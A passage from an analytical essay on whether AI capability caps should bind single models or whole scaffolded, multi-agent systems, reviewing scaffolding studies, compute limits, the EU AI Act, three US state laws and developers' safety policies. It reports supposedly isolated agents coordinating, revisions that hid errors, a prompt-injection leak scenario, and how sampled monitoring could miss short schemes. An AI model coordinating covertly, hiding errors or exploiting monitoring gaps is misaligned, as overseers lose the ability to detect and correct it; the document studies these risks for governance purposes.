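The organisation later gave its participants the easier job of checking arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. The groups could reject some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of only one to five steps.

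These results transfer only partly to AI. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so the reading time that ruined many relay turns would be much shorter. Copies of a model also have the same skills, and a developer can train them to leave good notes. But a model can still miss the line with the mistake, and its copies may all miss it too.

### Thousands of agents in 2026

AI companies now run more agents than Ought could have recruited people. Anthropic has had roughly 30,000 running at once, but it has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. If numbers alone were enough, that many agents should have far more than doubled the pace.

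Work that can't be split among the agents would explain the gap. If half of research time goes to steps that more agents can't speed up, such as waiting for a long training run or for a person to decide what to try next, even 30,000 agents can at most double the pace. The same agents may still produce an enormous amount of code, so Anthropic's finding is consistent with a large gain in output on some tasks and only a modest gain in the overall pace of research.

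Agents might do all the engineering for a project and still reach results that experts in the field would reject. In Meyerson and colleagues' terms, they would have managed the execution but lacked the insight. Running more copies of the agents would help only if some produced better findings and another copy could recognize those findings.

Large numbers of agents may also combine without anyone planning it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had coordinated in July. A rule that assessed each agent separately would have treated them as 1,200 small systems instead of one large one.

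None of these models was capped, and developers were replacing them with better ones every few months, so a change in the pace of research could come from better models, more agents or both. A cap would keep the models the same and so remove the most direct feedback loop, in which AIs help train more capable AIs that do the next round of research. Agents could still improve their own scaffolds, tools and checkers, and make computing cheaper. No developer has had to rely on these slower loops alone, so their combined effect is unknown.

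### Breadth, length, depth and volume again

The arguments do not all support the same kind of excess over the components, and most of them say little about depth.

| Argument or evidence | What it supports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification and HCH | Length, and depth if the hard step divides | Copies can pass on what they learn |
| Drexler's services | Breadth | New services stay within the cap |
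| Karnofsky's numbers and speed | Volume | Tasks can be shared, or copies run faster |
| Patchwork AGI | Breadth | Agents can find and use one another's skills |
| Companies | Breadth, length and volume, but seldom depth | Work can be split among employees |
| Kasparov's game | Some depth beyond the members, none beyond the best human | A good coordinator and plenty of time |
| Ought's experiments | Possibly length | Handovers are cheap and errors get caught |
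| Agents in 2026 | Volume | Few steps have to wait for people or training runs |

A population of human-level AIs can be superhuman in an ordinary sense through the breadth, length and volume of its work alone. No person can know every profession, work for 500 years on one question or do a million jobs at once. A regulator who wants to prevent AI from doing more than any human can would therefore have to limit the population as well as the model.

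A cap on models may work for longer if the regulator only wants to prevent discoveries beyond the best human minds. It is most likely to fail where the agents can reliably check their results, as in much of mathematics, or where they can spend years building a specialised tool that does what none of them can. AlphaGo's developers had the time to build such a tool, and they could reliably check its results because the rules of Go determine who wins each game.

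## Should a cap bind models or whole deployed systems?

A cap on models would leave developers free to add scaffolds, tools and copies, and some of the resulting systems would exceed the cap. Capping models may still be better than capping systems, because a narrow rule that inspectors can enforce may prevent more harm than a broad one they can't, and ability gained through a scaffold may be less dangerous than the same ability inside a model. A regulator could cap only models, cap whole systems, limit the computing power that systems use, or regulate the companies that build them.

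### Cap only the models

There are few large models, and training one takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can track those resources to see which companies are scaling up and to predict roughly what a new model will be able to do. They can then focus on a few large companies and leave everyone else alone. A scaffold, however, is only text and code, which one programmer can write, copy for free and change every day. A rule on scaffolds would apply to anyone whose software calls a model, and inspectors would never see most of that software.

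Some alignment researchers add that, at any given level of ability, a system that relies on its scaffold is safer than one that relies on a larger model. An agent that works in steps people can understand chooses each step by estimating what a person would do or approve of. It would therefore tend to avoid plans that people find unacceptable, and an operator could see any such plan in its notes and stop it. Training a single large model on results alone doesn't show how the model reaches them, and a more complex model has more room for hidden aims. Connecting weaker models through written instructions adds ability without making any of them more complex.

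A cap on systems alone would treat a readable team of models and an equally capable but opaque single model the same, and developers would probably choose the single model because it is simpler to run.

The same researchers worry that if a rule stopped all work on scaffolds for ten years, easy improvements to the permitted models would remain undiscovered, and whoever first broke the rule could then find many of them quickly. Allowing scaffolds spreads the gains over time and lets everyone see what the permitted models can do. This argument is strongest if scaffold gains eventually run out, because otherwise the early gains make the cap fail sooner.

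*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, makes a related case for building large systems from deliberately limited agents. Each agent would have limits on what it can observe, what it can do and the resources it can use. The designer would specify which inputs it accepts, which tools it may call and what records it must keep. In an office assistant, for example, an agent that handles both private data and untrusted web pages should not be able to send messages outside the company, because instructions on a malicious page could make it leak the data. When something goes wrong, investigators could trace the failure to one component and fix it without disturbing the rest. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system would have less general ability for the same amount of computing.

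Their proposal only partly supports a cap on models. In the office example, the danger returns if one agent holds the data, another has web access and a third has the outside connection, but they can pass anything to one another. The safety comes from limits on permissions and messages, which are part of the system. A rule that capped only models would let a developer connect the agents in any way. The agents in the proposal are also narrow specialists, whereas a cap at human-expert level would allow one model to plan, write code and persuade people.

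### Do the steps stay readable?

The system that solved the Towers of Hanoi made more than three million model calls, nearly all of them easy to follow. A person reading one call every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need nearly three years to finish. The reader would also have to know what the steps accomplish together, which was easy here mainly because people had written the plan.

The number of communicating pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents that can all message one another form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If one of the 1,000 is an orchestrator and every message goes through it, auditors have only 999 channels to watch. But this arrangement, the easiest to audit, also depends most on a single component, because the orchestrator sees every message and directs all the other agents.

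Hyland and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest several orchestrators with narrow duties that check one another, which brings back some of the complexity. They also concede that a group may be harder to predict than one model. They reply that auditors can read messages between agents, whereas the numbers inside a large model rarely match ideas people recognise. A group may therefore be "less mechanistically transparent but more governable". They offer no measurements of how readability changes as groups grow. Their reply also assumes that auditors know about every channel, but the roughly 1,200 agents that coordinated in July 2026 were supposedly isolated.

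Auditors could read a random sample of messages. A 1% sample has a 99% chance of including at least one message from a scheme that takes 500 messages, but only a 5% chance if the scheme takes five. Models could read every message, but this would cost more, and a monitor under the same cap may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches.

Whether the agents' notes stay readable also depends on how developers train the agents. Critics of the readability argument expect developers to train agents on whole tasks and reward only the results, which gives the agents no reason to keep their notes clear. Feng and colleagues already rewarded a model for its system's answer instead of its own. Revisions in Google's AI co-mathematician sometimes hid errors instead of correcting them. The chess system built on Leela is even less readable, because its language model reads numbers inside another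 network that mean nothing to a human.

On the other hand, a cap on models could help keep some of a system's abilities readable, because developers would have to leave them in the scaffold instead of training them into the next model. For example, a programmer could inspect the program that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the theory-of-mind tests.

The readability argument is therefore reasonable for small systems with a known plan, but unproven for large ones. A cap on models also wouldn't require anyone to keep messages readable, since that requirement would be a rule about systems.

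### Cap what is deployed

A model does harm only through the system that runs it, so supporters of capping whole systems want the regulator to measure the system. They doubt that a bare model's results still hold once a developer adds a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this by giving six leading models the same 2,617 questions directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses. Most of the excluded responses were a batch of 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini.

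The questions tested whether a model relies on social stereotypes, repeats common misconceptions, adopts a user's opinions to please them (*sycophancy*), or refuses the wrong requests. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the original's answer, and the original could then revise that answer once. In the third, *map-reduce*, the model split a question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate call and combined the results.

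On average, 75.9% of answers were safe without a scaffold. Map-reduce lowered this by 7.3 points, and the other two scaffolds lowered it by about 0.8 points each. The table shows the change for each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers, no scaffold | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three tests only) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
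| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Opus led Llama 4 by 18.2 points without a scaffold, but by only 1.8 points with map-reduce. On the sycophancy questions, the same scaffold made Opus worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. A regulator who knew only the bare models' scores and the scaffold's average effect would have badly misjudged both systems.

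However, much of the drop may come from the test format. Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the smaller questions, so the final call had to choose an option using answers written without seeing them. Gringras reran 200 questions on five models with the options restored to every call. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4. Opus, for example, gave 189 safe answers without a scaffold, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with the options restored.

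An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, concluded, "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding." The current paper is rightly more cautious. Restoring the options also changed the instructions in each call, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The post also relied on a test in which scaffolding made almost no difference when the question format stayed the same. But every call in that test received the whole question, so the scaffold wasn't dividing the task.

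The critic's small average effect hid a large change in how models answered the stereotype questions, even though the critic kept the answer options. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, while models correctly declined to guess slightly more often when it didn't. The critic had probably made them too cautious. In a further experiment, strong instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points in Opus and 22.0 in Mistral.

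The study measured how models tend to behave when they answer questions, not what they are able to do, and none of the systems acted in the outside world. It therefore supports testing the deployed configuration but is weak evidence of how far a system could exceed a capability cap. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, which is more direct evidence. Models judged safe individually have also proved unsafe when combined.

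The main objection to capping systems is that there are too many to test. With ten approved models and 20 optional tools, a developer who uses one model at a time can build more than ten million configurations. A regulator could test a few of them, but a customer could change a prompt or add a tool the next day. Many systems would also run privately, without any regulator knowing they existed. And as the lost answer options show, a system's poor result may be due more to the test than to the system. Systems need to be tested if they behave so differently from the bare model, but testing them takes more work and the results go out of date sooner.

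### Cap the computing that systems use

A regulator who can't inspect every scaffold could instead limit the advanced chips that every large system needs. Software is easy to copy and change, but these chips are scarce and only a few companies can make them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes this approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), an essay that calls for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence. Its web edition claims that a few hard global limits could keep AI's general capability at about human level.

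The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes that at most 10²⁷ operations go into any output of an AI model, and that no system run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. The second limit applies to the whole system of connected networks and software, so splitting the work among many copies would not avoid it. If a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, as in the earlier example, one system could run a million copies. That rules out the hundreds of millions Karnofsky described but still allows far more workers than any research laboratory has.

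Keep the Future Human defines the count for an output as all the computing that could have affected it, including training, data preparation, running the model, and the computing behind any other AI outputs the model used. The count for a program found by AlphaEvolve would include the computing behind the earlier programs it was developed from. If a company used a powerful private model to write a scaffold for a weaker one, the private model's training would count too, which would close one route around the cap.

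However, the counting stops where a person has significantly changed the input. A company might have an engineer rewrite part of the scaffold and then claim that the count restarts. It could also understate the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some existing counting rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work, such as abandoned branches and repeated computations.

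Even an accurate count is a poor measure of what a scaffold adds. If each of the three million calls in the Towers of Hanoi experiment took 10¹⁴ operations, the whole run would use less than a millionth of the proposed limit. A better scaffold may even need less computing. The harness that raised Astra's score also made the test cheaper to run. A limit on computing would stop a developer from gaining ability by making enormous numbers of calls, but not by organising a few calls better.

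The limits would also have to fall as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of about 23 times as much computing after three years. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that algorithmic progress may require lower limits or make computing largely irrelevant. It also concedes that a limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless it is set quite low. The specific limits are therefore mainly a defence against runaway superintelligence, a more modest aim than holding AI at human level.

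For systems below the limits, Aguirre relies on licensing and legal liability. A developer or operator of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would have to pay for harm it caused, even without being at fault. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. This rule suits composite systems, where the model, the scaffold and the tools may come from different companies that would otherwise blame one another.

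Weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for lighter rules. But a developer can put a passive model in a loop that carries out its suggestions, and the combined system is no longer passive. Courts and regulators would have to assess the assembled system, even if each part qualified by itself.

### Regulate the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating mainly companies. The law would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, and regulators would consider the company's activities as a whole. Financial and insurance regulators often work this way because risky products in those industries change quickly. In the United States, only five to ten firms build the most advanced AI.

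They argue against limits on models' training compute, starting with the example of OpenAI's o1, which was released in September 2024 and performed better when it had more compute to think about each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less compute than the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a California bill vetoed the same month. Scaffolds can also increase a system's abilities without increasing its models' training compute. Caputo likewise warns that rules built around ever-larger training runs will become less effective if developers stop relying on such runs.

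Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a threshold based on training compute would have to settle. Should it count failed training runs, or compute used to generate synthetic training data? If a regulated model discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to build a small model below the threshold, should the small model be regulated too? The same question arises when a powerful model writes a scaffold for a weaker one. A threshold based on the company's total spending avoids most of these questions, because the company stays regulated whether it puts a new ability into a model or a scaffold.

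Regulating the company would also cover systems it uses only internally. A developer could run thousands of agents on its own research without releasing anything, and a rule that applied only at public release would not cover them. An inspector with access to the company could examine the models, the scaffolds and the number of copies together.

But this approach decides only who must follow the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the requirements open, so a legislature that used their threshold would still have to choose between capping the company's models and capping its systems. The requirements could also be weak. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law or proposal yet requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It adds that the three leading developers have each abandoned or worked around some of their own safety commitments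 in the past two years. An article in Lawfare discusses an industry body, supervised by government, whose rules would bind all the leading developers. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that its rules would stifle development.

A spending threshold also misses capable outsiders, such as the independent researcher who briefly held the ARC-AGI-2 record. The companies that sold him access to their models could monitor how he used them, and a law could require them to. But they could not monitor someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

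### Where the positions part

The answer depends largely on how much scaffolds can add when no better model arrives. If their gains stay within a known range, a regulator can cap models somewhat below the level it wants systems to stay under. Suppose the margin allows for scaffolds that add as much capability as 20 times the training compute would. If the scaffolds' equivalent compute multiple starts at 1, meaning no gain, and doubles every year, the margin lasts a little over four years. If gains soon level off, it could last for the whole period of the cap. Nobody has observed a cap long enough to know which is more likely. A margin measured in training compute also would not cover tasks where search against a checker works unusually well.

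People who expect systems to remain readable can accept larger gains, because they think a system that exceeds the cap but works in steps people can follow may still be safer than a single model just below it. If systems become unreadable as they grow, accepting those gains no longer makes sense. The system would have the abilities the cap was meant to prevent, and inspectors who had tested only its models might wrongly believe it was safe.

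The choice also depends on who can build the strongest systems. Running a million agents takes a data centre, so limits on computing or rules for large companies could restrict how many agents run. A clever search with a good checker may need only one skilled person and a modest budget. Neither measure would constrain that person, and such searches are among the most likely ways for a system to solve problems that its model can't. Regulating developers therefore looks more complete to people who worry about huge populations of AIs than to people who worry about cheap scaffolds.

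How much inspectors can see depends on where the system runs. A company that hosts a model can see every call a customer makes to it, but if the customer divides a project among several providers, each sees only some of the steps. A data centre's operator may know how much computing a customer uses without knowing what it is for. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, outsiders may be unable to see anything. A regulator's best opportunity to control such models is before the developer publishes the weights, when the regulator can test the model with strong scaffolds and still block the release.

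## Do existing laws and company policies bind models or systems?

The European Union's AI Act, three American state laws and the leading developers' own policies all set rules for advanced AI, but none of them caps its capability. They require documents, tests, safeguards and incident reports, and a company that provides these may make its AI as capable as it can. Their drafters had to decide, as anyone drafting a cap would, whether each duty should apply to a model or to the system around it. Most applied the strictest duties to single models, usually those above a threshold of training compute, and to the companies that trained them. A strong system made from weaker models can therefore fall outside nearly all of these duties.

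### The European definitions

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can run with varying autonomy and uses its input to work out what outputs to produce, such as predictions, content or decisions. A *general-purpose AI model* "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and become part of many different systems. A *general-purpose AI system* is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes.

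Article 3 doesn't define "AI model" as a separate term. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, partly fills the gap. Under the recital, as the European Commission quotes it, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Even a very simple scaffold therefore turns a model into a system. In the Commission's preliminary view, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and constitutes a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

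The Act's rules for systems depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as certain systems for hiring or law enforcement. Amendments in July 2026 postponed those requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Systems also have to disclose when people are talking to an AI or when content is AI-generated. The Act sets no requirements for other systems. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that these would make up 85% of all systems. They could include a system that designed proteins better than any human biologist, because ability alone doesn't make a system high-risk.

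The EU AI Act's rules for models depend on ability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk* if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks. Because the definition compares models with one another, it sets no fixed upper level of ability. If every developer obeyed a cap at human-expert level, the best of the capped models would still count as having high-impact capabilities.

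The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to" (European Commission, *Recital 111*). This is the closest the Act comes to accounting for how a scaffold can make a model more powerful. But the Commission can designate only a model, and the resulting duties fall on that model's provider, even if another company supplied the tools. Article 3 also defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which is a poor fit for a danger that appears only when several weaker models work together.

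### When a modified model counts as a new one

A company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it makes a "significant change" in how general or capable the model is, or in its systemic risk, under Commission guidelines that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 18 July 2025. The Commission uses training compute as an indicator. The company becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is about 2.7 × 10²⁴.

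Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. For the model in the example, the second figure is 80 times lower than a third of the compute actually used, so a modifier who can't estimate that compute faces a much stricter test than one who can.

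A scaffold uses no training compute, so it can't reach any of these limits. The guidelines apply the words "significant change" to a modified model. A harness leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't qualify, even though those words could easily describe what the Provider Adapter harness did for GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Training a model to use its scaffold would rarely count either. Zhang and colleagues did this with 1,000 records, which took far less than a third of the compute used to train any modern model.

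The one-third test was not meant to cover such changes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet the test and expects the number to grow as companies spend more compute on them.

The test doesn't apply to the original developer, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission treats everything a developer makes from the same large pre-training run as one model, including later versions sold under new names. A developer that improves its own scaffold therefore doesn't create a new model, though its duties for the existing one continue.

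The counting rules also leave out much of what a stronger model can contribute. If a developer uses a private model to write training data for a smaller one and doesn't publish the data, the smaller model's total includes the compute used to write the data but not the compute used to train the private model. If the private model writes a scaffold instead, as Claude Opus 4.7 did for GPT-5.4-mini, there is no training data, so the scaffold adds nothing to the smaller model's total. Aguirre's proposed limit, by contrast, would include the compute used to train the private model.

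The Act might also not cover a system that its developer uses only internally. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or when it affects people's rights. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that ran thousands of agents purely on its own research might therefore have no duties under the Act, however capable the agents were together.

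### Scaffolds in the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and gives scaffolds a larger role than the Act does. Evaluators must try to bring out a model's full capabilities, for example by adjusting its scaffolding, tools and run-time computing. The second paragraph of Appendix 3.2, which the Commission lists as relevant to agents, requires tests to match, at a minimum, both what realistic attackers could get out of the model and the scaffolds and tools that people are expected to use with it.

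The chapter also names access to tools, including other AI models, and interactions between AI systems as sources of risk. A developer has to update its report on a model if new tools, more computing at run time or new uses in other systems seriously undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. A developer may therefore have to reassess an existing model because of a better scaffold.

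These standards would prevent some of the errors that come from testing a bare model, but they still start from one model. A developer has to consider how others might combine its model with other models, but nobody has to consider such combinations when every model in the system is below the systemic-risk level.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB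 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became *Public Act 104-0538*, have the same definition.

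Retrieval, extra calls and additional copies do not bring a system closer to the threshold, because they happen at run time and the threshold concerns training. A court might conceivably accept a new scaffold as a "material modification", but this would add only the computing used to make the scaffold, which is usually tiny compared with 10²⁶ operations.

California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is nearly the European definition of a *system*. A lawyer could therefore argue that a team of models is a single model whose training compute is the sum of its members'. On that reading, thirteen models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each would together pass the 10²⁶ threshold.

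The rest of the wording makes this argument weak. The laws refer to "the original training run" of one model, and they define a *frontier developer* as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A company that only connects existing models has not trained a model. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would rule out the argument altogether by defining a model as a "machine-based component of a system".

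The three laws do apply to some scaffolds around models that are already above the threshold. A *large frontier developer* (one with yearly revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also report on those risks before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The laws don't define that phrase, but the developer's framework must explain how it decides what qualifies. Developers might therefore differ on whether a major new scaffold counts as a substantial modification.

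Regulators can also learn about scaffolds through reports on developers' internal use of models. Large frontier developers must send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models. If a developer put an old frontier model into a much stronger research system, a proper assessment should cover the change. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of whether the developer has complied with the rules on its framework and reports, but the law sets no limit on what the developer's systems can do.

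Legislators also foresaw that customers would combine models with other programs. All three laws define *deploying* a frontier model to include making it available for "combination with other software". A developer can disregard harm from such a combination only if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If a frontier model plans an attack and an ordinary scanning program finds the weak points, the model has contributed, and its developer should have considered the risk. The company that connected the two programs has no duties under these laws unless it has also trained a frontier model.

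California's legislature recognised that the threshold may leave out dangerous models, warning in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk" and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training begins. These preferences favour a compute threshold over a definition based on whole systems, since nobody knows before training which scaffolds a model will have.

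### The companies' own policies

Developers' voluntary policies rely more on tests of ability than on training compute, so they consider scaffolds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework aimed to estimate the most an attacker could get from a model, so testers were to use the best available scaffolds and the model's most capable settings. The framework covered new models and agentic systems that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, including important ones that OpenAI used only internally. A significant change in how OpenAI deployed an existing model could also call for a new assessment. A better scaffold was therefore enough to trigger an assessment if OpenAI judged the improvement to be large.

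The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise had testers give models suitable scaffolding. The stated reason was to assess the systems that people would probably build with a model, as well as the model itself. After a model's first release, Google DeepMind would assess a later version if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. A new scaffold fits this trigger less clearly than it fits OpenAI's, because Google DeepMind's policy refers to new versions of the model.

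Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a trigger that directly accounted for scaffold improvements. Version 2.2 (May 2025) required testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. A full assessment was due when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, as indicated by either a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure those improvements.

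A six-month interval would catch slow progress in scaffolds but could miss a sudden jump. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which relies on periodic risk reports. These reports can also account for a better scaffold when no new model has appeared, though perhaps months after people start using it.

Each of the three policies binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. The policies don't bind a customer that builds its own system from the company's models.

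### A strong system built from three weaker models

Suppose a software firm uses three models from three developers. Each took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the European and American thresholds. The firm does no training itself, but adds a router, web search, a code interpreter and a program that checks results, then sells the system as a research assistant in Europe and the three American states. With many copies running at once, the system finds software flaws better than any single model on the market.

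| Rules | Duties of the three developers | Duties of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, information for companies that use the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | None, because it has not modified a model |
| AI Act, systems | None for supplying the models alone | Respect the bans and tell users that they are dealing with AI; further duties if the intended use is high-risk |
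| California, New York and Illinois | None for these models | None |
| Developers' own policies | Whatever tests each developer has promised | None |

In Europe, the firm is a *downstream provider*, a company that builds an AI model into a system. It has some duties there, but none requires it to test how dangerous the system's abilities are unless the system is meant for a high-risk use. The three developers have to tell the firm what their models can and can't do. The rules for general-purpose models don't require the firm to tell the developers what it has built, because those rules apply only to model providers. Each developer could therefore have tested its own model properly without knowing about the other two.

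The Commission could try to designate one of the models as carrying systemic risk because of the tools it can use. It would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, which would be difficult if the system's ability depended on all three models. Designation would also place the duties on that model's developer, who might have had no part in building the system.

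The firm would become a provider if it retrained one of the models with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, since that is more than a third of the original compute. Even then, its duties as a provider would cover only the modification. The Act could thus impose duties for compute-heavy training that improved the system slightly, but none for a scaffold that used little compute and improved it a great deal.

If training each model had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations instead, the European rules on systemic risk would presumptively apply to the three developers. Under the Code of Practice, they would have to test their models with realistic scaffolds and tools. The American laws still wouldn't apply to these models. The position of the firm that built the system would not change in either place.

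The result would be much the same if the firm were already a large frontier developer because of another model. California requires the developer's framework to cover its "frontier models", and these three would remain below the threshold. California and Illinois also encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models. A company could therefore have full duties for its largest model but none under these laws for a more capable system it assembled from smaller ones.

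## How could a cap on a whole system be defined and checked?

Suppose a drug company builds a research assistant on a capped model. The assistant searches the web with a supplier's tool, sends some questions to another firm's agent and shows its results to a chemist, who decides what to ask next. A month later, the supplier improves the search tool. Before an inspector can say whether the assistant exceeds a cap on systems, someone has to decide whether the system includes the original search tool, the improved version, the other firm's agent and the chemist.

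### Where does a system end?

The simplest system boundary includes only what one company controls. An inspector would know whom to ask for records, but the company could stay under the cap by buying the missing ability from another firm. For example, it could have that firm's agent do all the difficult chemistry, and neither firm's own system would exceed the cap.

The widest boundary includes everything that could have affected the answer. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* counts compute this way, including any earlier computation unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. Web search makes such a count nearly impossible. If a leading model wrote one web page in ten, a search that returns ten pages has a 65% chance of including at least one page by that model, and the model's training would then count towards the assistant's total. The count leaves out that training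 if a person has significantly changed the text, but an inspector can't tell from the page whether someone has.

A boundary between these two could depend on what human experts have. If experts use the same search engine as the assistant, it can count as part of the surroundings for both. The other firm's agent would belong to the system if the assistant does worse without it and experts have nothing similar. An inspector could disconnect the agent and repeat the test to see whether the assistant does worse.

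Sometimes nobody chose to connect the parts of a system. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that one agent may retrieve a result that another computed earlier, without knowing where it came from. Agents may also influence one another's decisions by chance.

The hardest part is deciding whether the chemist counts as part of the system. If she does, a cap at human-expert level makes little sense, because an expert with a calculator already exceeds an expert without one. If she doesn't, the company can give a person the one step that its models can't do and have only the rest tested. For Tomašev and colleagues, what matters is who sets the goals. By that criterion, the chemist who chooses the questions is a user, while a technician who only carries out the assistant's instructions is part of the system.

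Definitions of an agent don't settle which systems a cap should cover either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts software as an agent only if it works in a loop, acting and then adapting to the outcome. A rule that used this definition would miss a system that makes 500 separate attempts at a problem and has a program pick the best.

Strictly speaking, every update creates a new system, so the definition of a cap has to include how long a test result stays valid and which changes invalidate it.

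### Why inspectors can't test every combination

Once the boundary is settled, an inspector could try to test every system that developers might build from a list of approved components. Each component is either in or out, so *n* components form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. Ten components form 1,023 sets, which a large laboratory could test. Twenty form 1,048,575, which would take one machine about 120 years at an hour per test. A thousand machines could finish in about six weeks, but thirty components would take them over 120 years. The real number of systems is far larger, because developers can also vary the instructions, the number of copies of each component and the order in which components work.

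Shortcuts miss some of the dangerous combinations. Testing only the full set of 20 components can miss what a smaller set can do, because components can interfere with one another, as the parts of Llama 3.1's scaffold did. Testing every pair takes only 190 tests, but it would miss the leak in the office assistant, which needed private data, untrusted web pages and a connection to the outside all at once. Testing every set of up to three components takes 1,350 tests and still misses abilities that need four or more.

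Any workable definition therefore leaves most combinations untested, so it has to rely on a safety margin, a ban on untested changes, or something easier to measure than ability.

### Test the model with the best known scaffolds

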